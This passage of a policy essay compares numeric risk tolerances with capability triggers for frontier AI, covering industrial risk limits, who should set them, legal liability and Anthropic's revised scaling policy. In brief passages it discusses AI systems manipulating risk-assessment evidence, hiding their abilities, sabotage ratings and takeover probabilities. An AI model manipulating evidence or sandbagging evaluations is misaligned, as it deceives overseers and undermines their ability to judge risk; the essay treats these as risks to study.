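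This matters most for the triggers about misaligned AI and automated research. The policy warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment, and that people would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. A trial like Hong and colleagues' may be harder for a model to recognise as a test, because real novices ask the questions over several weeks of ordinary laboratory work.

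Numeric tolerances would not solve the problem, since a model that hid its abilities would lower the estimated risk as well.

### How much a test narrows the dispute

Anthropic's experience supports much of what the risk researchers had argued. SaferAI complained that choosing a trigger involves a hidden judgement about acceptable risk. Deciding whether a model has reached the trigger also requires judgement, based on a similar mixture of test scores, expert opinion and guesses about how people will use the model. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

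A trigger may still be easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe. METR's range for the speed of AI progress spans a factor of a little over two. When Parry and colleagues asked about the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak, even the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. The two ranges measure different kinds of disagreement, but the second is much wider.

An inconclusive test can also be informative. According to METR's post, people had disagreed widely about how well novices would do without AI, and the trial gave them a baseline. If a later trial finds that AI adds 15 percentage points, that result will be easier to interpret. The risk estimates that Parry and colleagues collected also moved closer together, though perhaps not only because of the trial.

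Acting cautiously under doubt also worked in 2025, in that Anthropic's models had the stricter safeguards before anyone had settled whether they needed them. Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable. METR's post also recommends adding safeguards before the question is settled, because filters take months to build and get better with use. But Anthropic warned that it might be impossible for one company to implement the safeguards for more capable models alone, and this became one of its reasons for no longer promising to do so. A company can act on a suspicion much more easily when the remedy is a filter than when it is a long pause in development.

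Anthropic had hoped that reaching a trigger would help it convince governments and other companies to act, but it reported that its uncertainty about whether one had been reached left it with a weak public case.

A company that acts before it is sure a model has reached a trigger also has to decide what probability is high enough. If there is a 10% chance that a model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, most people would probably want the safeguards. At 1% or 0.1%, the answer depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and how many people could die if the company wrongly left them out.

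## Who may decide how many deaths are acceptable

A company that knew exactly how dangerous its model was would still have to decide whether the danger was acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a further reason why numeric tolerances are hard to adopt. It wrote in 2025 that setting them would mean "engaging in difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs", and that people from every stage of AI development and use should take part. Koessler and colleagues list some of these tradeoffs, such as how much a human life is worth, how much future generations matter, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor.

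People disagree about how many deaths the benefits of AI could justify, about whether one huge disaster is worse than many small ones that together kill as many people, and about who has the right to choose for everyone else. Better risk estimates would not settle any of these disputes.

### The half that is already public

Developers and lawmakers have already published figures for one half of a numeric tolerance, the severity of the harm. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it set this threshold high to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its safety measures also cover many lesser harms.

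Lawmakers chose much lower figures. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), a risk counts as catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material" and involves a frontier model playing a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, set the figure at 100 people.

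New York's RAISE Act changed in the same way. The version first signed set the figure at 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators then amended the act to use California's definition. The current wording, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), is "more than fifty people" or $1 billion in property damage. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

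Both laws count only harm from a single incident. If a model helped ten attackers kill 40 people each, it would contribute to 400 deaths without reaching the 50-person figure. The figures also determine which risks a company must assess and report, not how many deaths the state will accept.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with these laws, defines severe harm as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company's other definition requires at least 40 times as many victims.

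Neither the laws nor OpenAI's frameworks state an acceptable probability. The phrase "foreseeable and material" describes likelihood in words. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and will not deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". But the section on accepting risk gives no figure for those levels, and OpenAI judges whether risk is acceptable largely by capability tiers.

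Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk when the New York City Council questioned them in October 2026, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the same hearing that he put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". A legislature could still set a limit without an agreed estimate of the risk, because a limit depends on how much risk people will accept.

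### Limits in other industries

Regulators in other industries have had to choose both figures. Most of the limits below come from Koessler and colleagues. The Czech limit comes from a survey of several industries cited in *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

| Field | Harm covered | Maximum | Broadly acceptable |
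|---|---|---|---|
| American aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour | – |
| British nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant per year | 1 in a million per plant per year |
| British transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |
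| Czech hazardous facilities | An accident that kills 1,000 people or more | 1 in 10 billion a year | – |

The strictness of a risk limit depends on its unit as well as its number. If a country's airlines flew 20 million hours a year, a failure that occurred at exactly the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour would happen about once every 50 years. A limit of one in a billion per year for all those flights together would be 20 million times stricter.

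The annual chance that regulators accept of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million in Britain to 1 in 100 billion in Switzerland, a 100,000-fold difference. Some of the difference may arise because the limits cover different activities. It still supports the Frontier Model Forum's view that agreement would be difficult, but it also shows that regulators can set a limit without first agreeing with those in other countries.

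Regulators can also revise a limit later. Anderson-Samways and colleagues report that Britain's Health and Safety Executive set a maximum of 1 in 10,000 a year for such accidents in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The International Maritime Organization still uses the older figure for some purposes.

Koessler and colleagues found three ways of choosing a limit. Some regulators looked at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. Others looked at industries with similar benefits, as the American nuclear regulator did when it compared nuclear power with coal. A few weighed costs and benefits systematically. But most seem to have reviewed the limits in other industries or countries and copied them, which may be why so many set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million a year.

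### Weighing benefits against deaths

Koessler and colleagues think AI may need the systematic approach because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits. Their main example is shipping, where regulators estimated aviation's benefit to society for each death it risks, measuring benefit by airlines' revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships.

If a regulator allowed AI companies one expected death a year for every $2 billion of revenue, a company with revenue of $100 billion would be allowed 50 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. If its revenue doubled, the risk it could impose would double too, even on people who had never used its products. But revenue can understate the benefits. If researchers used a model to discover a medicine, the developer might earn only the price of a subscription, however many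 lives the medicine saved.

Regulators also have to decide how much a company should spend on reducing risk. Many set two limits on the risk. Above the higher limit, the activity is unacceptable, however much it would cost to make it safer. Between the two, the company must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. An AI company's safeguard could also block legitimate biologists from using a model, and someone would have to decide how much of that was disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

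According to Koessler and colleagues, a technology's benefits should influence where regulators set the upper limit, but not whether a company has to obey it. A developer whose model exceeded the limit could not then argue that the model was too useful to hold back.

A limit based on total harms and benefits can also be unfair to the people who bear the risk. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators can correct for this, as American rules for oil and gas facilities do by setting stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Other ways of judging risk depend on whether the people affected have consented, and someone who died in an epidemic started with AI's help might never have agreed to the risk.

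### When one disaster is worse than many

Some regulators are stricter about large accidents than their expected death tolls would require. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the yearly limit on the probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is:

1/100,000 ÷ N²

For ten deaths, N is 1 and the limit is 1 in 100,000. For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is 1 in a billion. The larger accident kills 100 times as many people but must be 10,000 times less likely, so the rule allows only a hundredth as many expected deaths from it.

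Under the same formula, the limit for an AI-aided attack that killed a million people would be 1 in a quadrillion a year. Dividing by N instead of N², which treats every expected death alike, would make the limit 1 in 10 billion. Nobody could show that an AI model met either limit, so a regulator might have to accept a much looser limit for AI than the Dutch accept for reactors, or conclude that the most dangerous models should not exist.

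The disagreement grows wider when the risk is extinction. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people and a 1 in 80 million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people alive both amount to 100 expected deaths a year. Someone who also counted the future generations who would never be born would want a much stricter limit. The limit might be looser for those who think advanced AI would save millions of lives, because people would also die if it were delayed.

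Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is greater or harder to reverse. They acknowledge that a stricter limit makes false alarms more common, so society loses more of the benefits of models that are in fact safe.

### Anthropic's thresholds beside other industries' limits

In March 2024, Anderson-Samways and colleagues compared the limits in other industries with Anthropic's first policy. The policy gave thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Anthropic had tentatively suggested that a model would reach the policy's fourth safety level when AI became the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons.

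Anderson-Samways and colleagues took Anthropic's threshold to mean that the risk from AI misuse would have to equal the risk from all other sources. Earlier research had put the chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people without AI's help at about 1 in 100 a year, so the threshold implied a similar probability. In the industries surveyed, limits on the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion. The threshold was about 100 times higher than the loosest of these limits.

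The comparison overstates how much risk Anthropic was prepared to accept. Anderson-Samways and colleagues point out that Anthropic's threshold determined when stronger safeguards would begin, so it applied to the risk before those safeguards. Limits in other industries usually apply to a plant or aircraft with its safety systems working. The threshold was also only a suggestion, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

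Anderson-Samways and colleagues objected to measuring AI risk against other risks, and their objection does not depend on the exact figures. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% before the threshold applied. If governments got better at preventing biological attacks, a model could reach the threshold without becoming more dangerous. A company could also choose the highest published estimate of the non-AI risk, which would make its model look less significant. They recommended stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, such as 0.01 percentage points. They tentatively proposed using the maximum limits from other industries for Anthropic's fourth level and limits 100 times stricter for its third.

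Disagreement about values matters less when a risk exceeds every limit under discussion. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey expected advanced AI to add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a large epidemic, even with safeguards. That is ten times the loosest limit in the IAPS comparison, and that limit applies to much smaller disasters. But the survey covered AI use worldwide, while many industrial limits apply to a single facility. A regulator would have to decide how to divide a worldwide limit among developers before using it to judge one model.

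### Who has the standing to choose

Koessler and colleagues accept that choosing a tolerance is difficult, but they think this is a reason to start early. Companies already accept some risk on society's behalf whenever they release a model, and a public discussion needs time. Ideally, regulators would choose the tolerance, because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. Regulators have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives to protect those people. If regulators do not define tolerances, companies should.

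In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, also argue that private companies "must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough'". They want governments, academics and civil society to help set and oversee thresholds for intolerable risk, and point out that food and drug companies cannot be the sole judges of their own products' safety. A related Berkeley white paper recommends thresholds in eight areas, including weapons, cyberattacks and discrimination, with margins of safety to allow for uncertainty.

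Newman and colleagues apply this criticism to capability triggers too. When Google reported that a model had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, they found it "chilling" that the company alone had decided where to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. If a company has no right to decide how many deaths are acceptable, it is hard to see why it should be allowed to choose a trigger that has the same effect. The Frontier Model Forum's call for many parties to take part is therefore a better argument for involving outsiders in decisions about either kind of threshold than for preferring triggers.

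*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of the largest group of experts to address the question in these terms. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere ran the survey with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 and received responses from 166, who rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

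| Statement about thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Companies alone should set them | -1.43 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | -0.42 |
| Governments and companies should both set them | -0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others should set them | 1.08 |

The experts thus rejected the arrangement closest to current practice, in which companies choose first and governments may take over later. They were also unenthusiastic about leaving the choice to governments alone. A regulator that consulted widely, as the American nuclear regulator did in the 1980s, might still satisfy many of them. They supported input from the general public (0.66) less strongly than input from academics (1.43), and some worried that the public lacked the technical knowledge.

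The surveyed experts agreed much less about how to choose a numeric tolerance. They mildly supported using expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis (each about 0.6), and were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life. They also tended to agree that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82), so many seem to have seen those limits as a starting point at best. Their average response was exactly zero on whether a company should be forbidden to deploy a model that exceeded its tolerance.

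Private-sector respondents were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (-0.08), while the others mildly favoured it (0.70), a difference directly relevant to developers' preference for triggers. The private-sector group was small, however, and not limited to AI developers. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the survey's wording may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Schuett had co-written the paper by Koessler and colleagues, which shaped some of the survey's definitions.

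The researchers also ran an online consultation open to anyone, which drew 45 participants. Eight stressed the need to consult the public when setting thresholds. One objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Volunteers for such a consultation are unlikely to represent the public, and the researchers did not ask them how much risk they would personally accept.

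No single regulator represents everyone at risk. American nuclear rules protect people within a fixed distance of a plant, but an epidemic or cyberattack could cause harm anywhere. If California chose a probability to go with its figure of 50 people, it would be choosing for people in Brazil and India who cannot vote there. If a company chose the probability, Californians would have no vote either.

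In the United States, developers still largely decide how much risk is acceptable. The Associated Press's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that states and cities were considering regulation because Congress had not acted, and that President Trump had signed an agreement in September largely allowing companies to police themselves. If companies wait for a government to set a risk tolerance, they will keep making that choice themselves with each release.

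### Whether a trigger avoids the judgement

The risk researchers' case of an invented weapon shows how much a trigger depends on values. The company in that case tolerates an added 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, which matches the British maximum for transporting dangerous substances. Under that tolerance, a model without safeguards could raise a group's chance of making the weapon by ten percentage points.

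Under the level that British regulators consider broadly acceptable, 1 in a million, the model could raise it by only 0.1 points, and under the Swiss maximum by only 0.0001 points. No practical trial could detect either change. At least in this example, a company that waits for evidence of "significant" help has therefore rejected the stricter limits, perhaps without discussing them. It can come closer to meeting them by adding safeguards as soon as it cannot rule out the danger, as Anthropic did in 2025.

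A trigger can still let people with different values act together. Suppose one person would accept an added yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and another only 1 in a million. If a model raised the chance of making the weapon by 30 points, it would add about 1 in 3,300 to the yearly risk, and both would want safeguards. If it raised the chance by only five points, the first person would release it and the second would not. A trigger set at ten points would settle that disagreement in the first person's favour.

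They would also disagree about how good the safeguards on the more dangerous model had to be. The first person would accept safeguards that kept two-thirds of malicious groups from getting the model's help, while the second would require them to stop all but one group in 300. OpenAI decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with recommendations from its own Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate". It documents its reasons, but without a stated probability the two people could not tell whose standard it had used.

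## Whether a written number increases legal liability

A company that chose a numeric risk tolerance would have to write it down, which its lawyers might not want. If its model later contributed to a deadly disaster, the victims' families could show a court a document in which the company had accepted a stated chance of such deaths.

No developer appears to have publicly cited legal liability as a reason for declining to state a tolerance. Anthropic's policy does not mention it. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the policy's 2026 rewrite, explained the changes at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Speaking for himself, he cited rigid commitments and poor incentives, not lawsuits. Koessler and colleagues also did not include liability among the main objections to tolerances they discussed in 2024.

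The argument rests on inferences about how companies usually behave. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, unless the law requires otherwise, companies "will tend to suppress the documentation of dangers" to avoid accountability. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of American companies' annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, suggests that fear of liability may discourage firms from acknowledging the limitations of AI tools. Both inferences concern written admissions in general, so applying them to numeric tolerances requires a further guess.

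### What a claimant could do with the number

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. *The 6D effect*, a forum post for people working on frontier AI, explains that this makes companies careful about what they write, because courts are much more likely to hold a company liable if claimants can prove that it knew of the danger. A single email may be enough to prove this. *Pitfalls* quotes a 2016 guide from the legal website FindLaw, which warns that an opposing lawyer can use such documents to "swing a judge or a jury to their side".

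A number could also help a claimant show that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence. Under it, a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

Suppose a company releases a model that just meets its tolerance, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. In recent years, the US Department of Transportation has valued preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules. At that value, the expected loss is:

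1/10,000 × 1,000 × $13 million = $1.3 million a year

If a filter costing $500,000 a year would have removed the risk, leaving it out looks negligent. If the filter cost $5 million, the company could use its own number to mount a reasonable defence for leaving it out. For an attack that killed a million people, the same probability would give an expected loss of $1.3 billion a year, and the company would struggle to justify leaving out almost any filter.

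The two sides might still argue about which number to use. In the earlier example of compounding errors, the average was about seven times the middle estimate. Using the average would raise the expected loss from $1.3 million to about $9 million, so the $5 million filter would be a precaution the company should have taken.

A company that never wrote down a probability would still be subject to this test, because the claimant could hire an expert to estimate one. But the company could dispute the expert's figure more easily than its own. In practice, judges usually ask juries what a reasonably careful person would have done, without giving them a formula. The claimant would also have to prove that the model contributed to the attack, and a written tolerance would be little help in proving that.

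Developers have already published a good deal of evidence that a claimant could quote to show they foresee catastrophic harm. Their frameworks describe how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

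A written risk tolerance would add evidence that the company had considered a particular chance of killing people and accepted it. This evidence matters most for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. In California, a claimant can seek them by showing that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety.

### The Ford Pinto and the mock jurors

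The usual example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*. In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver and severely burned Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. In 1978, a jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced sum in 1981. The appeal court wrote that Ford could have fixed the design cheaply but delayed the fix by "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

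The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the Ford memo for which many people remember the Grimshaw case had little to do with the verdict. In the memo, Ford valued a life at $200,000 and concluded that a safety improvement would cost $137 million and bring benefits of only $49.5 million. Ford had written it for the federal safety regulator, about fuel leaks in rollovers of all American makes of car, and the jury never saw it. The jury did see other documents, including one about the money Ford would save by delaying better protection for fuel tanks.

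*The 6D effect* attributes Ford's liability to its leaders ignoring warnings about the fuel system. If that reading is right, any company that records a danger and does nothing risks liability, whether or not it uses numbers. The case is then weaker evidence that juries punish companies for calculating a risk.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested that claim more directly in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). He gave nearly 500 jury-eligible people descriptions of a car maker whose design had led to deaths. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save. This comparison did not protect the company from punitive damages and tended to increase them. Mock jurors also awarded more when the company had placed a higher value on life, apparently because they used its figure as a starting point for their own.

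This result is perverse, because a company that values lives more highly will pay for more precautions. It also suggests that an AI developer could not protect itself from a jury by choosing a generous figure. But a risk tolerance needn't put a price on life, so jurors would not have the same figure to start from. And the participants read only short summaries about cars, whereas jurors in a real trial would hear the company defend its analysis and discuss the case with one another before deciding.

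### Capability triggers create exposure too

A company that publishes a capability trigger has publicly stated which protections it thinks a dangerous model needs. If it then releases such a model without them, a claimant can argue that the company broke its own safety standard and doesn't need a probability to do so.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require companies to follow the frameworks they publish. Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty against a large developer that breaks its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is less than one year's expected loss in the example above. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that SB 53 does not focus on liability for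 harm, unlike SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed a year earlier. Victims would mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest estimate that turned out to be wrong should be safe. But if a company reported a risk of 1 in 10,000 when its own experts' estimates averaged 1 in 1,400, the attorney general could compare the two figures. If the company had instead called the risk "very unlikely", that description would arguably fit both figures.

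Vague wording therefore carries less legal risk than a number, whether or not that is why developers use it. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* found that 43% of the companies whose annual reports it examined described AI as a material risk, often in vague, hypothetical or boilerplate language. Developers' use of words such as "significantly" fits this pattern, but it also fits their stated view that nobody can estimate the probabilities well.

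Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence on whether liability is a concern. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says that a separate compliance framework covers its duties under SB 53, while the scaling policy remains voluntary. The stated reason is to keep the policy focused on the measures most central to catastrophic risk. The separation may also make it harder for the state to penalise Anthropic for breaking its more ambitious promises, though the company has not given that as a reason.

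However, much of what Anthropic's scaling policy requires could create damaging evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by other companies' models. It must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and share the unredacted explanation with at least 200 employees. Viscusi's mock jurors punished the car maker for a similar analysis. Fear of lawsuits has evidently not stopped Anthropic from recording that it weighed the danger and went ahead, so at most it could help explain why the company does this in words rather than numbers.

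A written number need not bring ruinous liability. Aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators work to numeric limits, and although they still face lawsuits, they have legal protections that an AI developer would lack if it chose its own tolerance. Regulators set or approve their limits, so a manufacturer can tell a jury that it met a public standard. American courts generally treat such compliance as evidence of reasonable care, though seldom as a complete defence. A law dating from 1957 also caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident.

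### Ways to make an honest number safer

The most direct remedy is for a regulator to set the limit, so that no company has to defend its own choice of an acceptable death toll. Campos and colleagues advise developers to seek regulators' guidance where available and to justify any large departure from other industries' limits, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. Where no regulator has set a limit, a company that wrote such an analysis would be producing the same kind of document as the notorious Pinto memo.

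However, if meeting the official limit became a complete defence, a company would have no legal reason to do better. In the worked example, it could leave out the $500,000 filter even though the filter would prevent an expected loss of $1.3 million a year. Courts could avoid this by continuing to treat meeting the limit as the minimum required, but the limit would then protect companies less.

Companies could instead file their estimates confidentially. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and exempts these summaries from public records requests. A claimant could still demand the company's own copies in a lawsuit. Secrecy would also prevent outside experts from finding mistakes, and letting them do so was one of SaferAI's main reasons for wanting companies to publish their calculations.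 Anthropic's policy partly solves this problem by having outside reviewers see a nearly complete risk report and publish their opinion of it.

A safe harbour offers stronger protection by shielding a company from some penalties if it meets certain conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. These companies could receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious cases or cases of bad faith. This would suit a company that discovered its safeguards were weaker than it had promised, but it would be less suitable for a risk tolerance. A tolerance covers the risk that remains after the company has done everything it intends to do, so the company would have no violation to report or correct.

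Safe harbours can also weaken the incentive to be careful. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warns that if companies are not liable for the harm they cause, whether because of new safe harbours or for other reasons, insurance will no longer track risk accurately. An insurer that expected to pay $1.3 million a year in claims would charge at least that much, and might lower the premium if the company added a filter. With full immunity there would be no claims to insure, so adding the filter would not save the company any money.

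For the largest disasters, insurance might not work well in any case. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. At $13 million a life, a million deaths would come to $13 trillion, far more than any developer could pay. A company that can lose only what it owns has too little financial reason to prevent a disaster of that size, with or without a safe harbour.

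Lawmakers could also leave liability in place and restrict only the use of the estimate as evidence. American federal courts already bar claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. Congress has given similar protection to the surveys that states conduct to find dangerous stretches of road. A similar rule for AI would let a company estimate its risk without giving claimants a probability to use against it. But if the company had found a high risk and ignored it, the victims would lose their best proof. An exception for bad faith would help them, though a judge would have to read the estimate to decide whether the exception applied.

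*Pitfalls*, by contrast, treats the legal force of written warnings as useful. *The 6D effect* likewise encourages employees to put their concerns in writing, because a company that has received a written warning has more reason to act on it. *Pitfalls* recommends making documentation compulsory, so that companies cannot protect themselves by keeping quiet, and so that the public and courts can judge how well each company manages risk.

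Companies might respond as they do in their annual reports, where they must disclose material risks to investors and many use language too general to be of much use. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* suggests more specific rules, like those introduced for cybersecurity. Rules for a risk tolerance would have to specify the harm, the period and the method of estimation. Otherwise, a company could comply by writing that it accepts only a very low risk.

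## Whether a company can hold itself to either rule

A company that set itself a limit, whether a capability trigger or a number, would have to keep to it while its competitors carried on. In February 2026, Anthropic decided it could no longer promise to do so. It had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but the rewritten policy dropped that language.

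### The cost of stopping alone

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which each company's best course depends on what the others do. The total risk from AI comes from every developer's models. Anthropic argued that if one company paused development to build safeguards and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

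Whether stopping alone backfires depends on how the other companies respond. Suppose five companies each add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, or about 5 in 1,000 in total. If the most careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4 in 1,000. But if its rivals abandon safeguards they had copied from it, and each now adds 1.5 in 1,000, the total rises to 6 in 1,000. In this example, stopping makes the world less safe only if the rivals' combined risk rises by more than 25%.

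Anthropic's leaders think the company makes its rivals safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that the strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's policy does not estimate either effect, so an outsider cannot tell which is larger.

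Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also had a more practical reason for it. Staff understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached its higher triggers, and the company's leaders thought models could reach them within two years. He saw no plausible way to have that protection in place in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the use of models so heavily that it would have a similar effect.

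These arguments against promising to stop apply to both triggers and numeric tolerances, but they aren't reasons to avoid stating a tolerance. A company could publish the highest risk it considers acceptable, report that its models exceed it, and explain why it is continuing anyway.

### What replaced the promise

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are close for the trigger on known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They are much further apart for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states, or malicious employees with the highest levels of access, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.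 Anthropic's own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and test its models' alignment and its safeguards. The company says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which require a model that has reached the automated-research trigger. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor at that level could make such an argument, it would wait until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

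Anthropic said in November that it had met the trigger, so these promises may already matter. But that same month, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes the first situation unlikely. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

The old promise also had exceptions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up recklessly enough to threaten an imminent global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its protections if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic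 used to begin with strong future protections and could weaken them if others did not match them. In their account, it now begins with weaker protections and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

To keep pressure on itself, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls ambitious but achievable, and grades its own progress. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the combined participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, but finished in October. Karnofsky thinks goals like this motivate staff better than an abstract standard of low risk that they see no way of meeting. But a company can reach every goal on such a list while the risk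 from its models grows.

The other addition is a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers Anthropic's public models and its more dangerous internal ones. It must assess the residual risk for each danger and overall. The old policy mainly required Anthropic to show that a model was below a trigger or had the right protections, so in this respect the new one is closer to what the risk researchers wanted.

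### Ratings in words

Anthropic wrote in February that the reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but their main claims and overall ratings are in words. Earlier that month, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty.

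A company can sensibly raise a rating for that reason. If its best guess stays at 1 in 10,000, but it now sees a 10% chance that it has missed something and the true figure is 1 in 100, its average estimate rises to about 1 in 900. Readers cannot tell from the rating alone whether Anthropic's estimate changed this much or by a few per cent.

Outside reviewers have accepted the ratings more readily than the arguments for them. METR (2026) agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident in the rating because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

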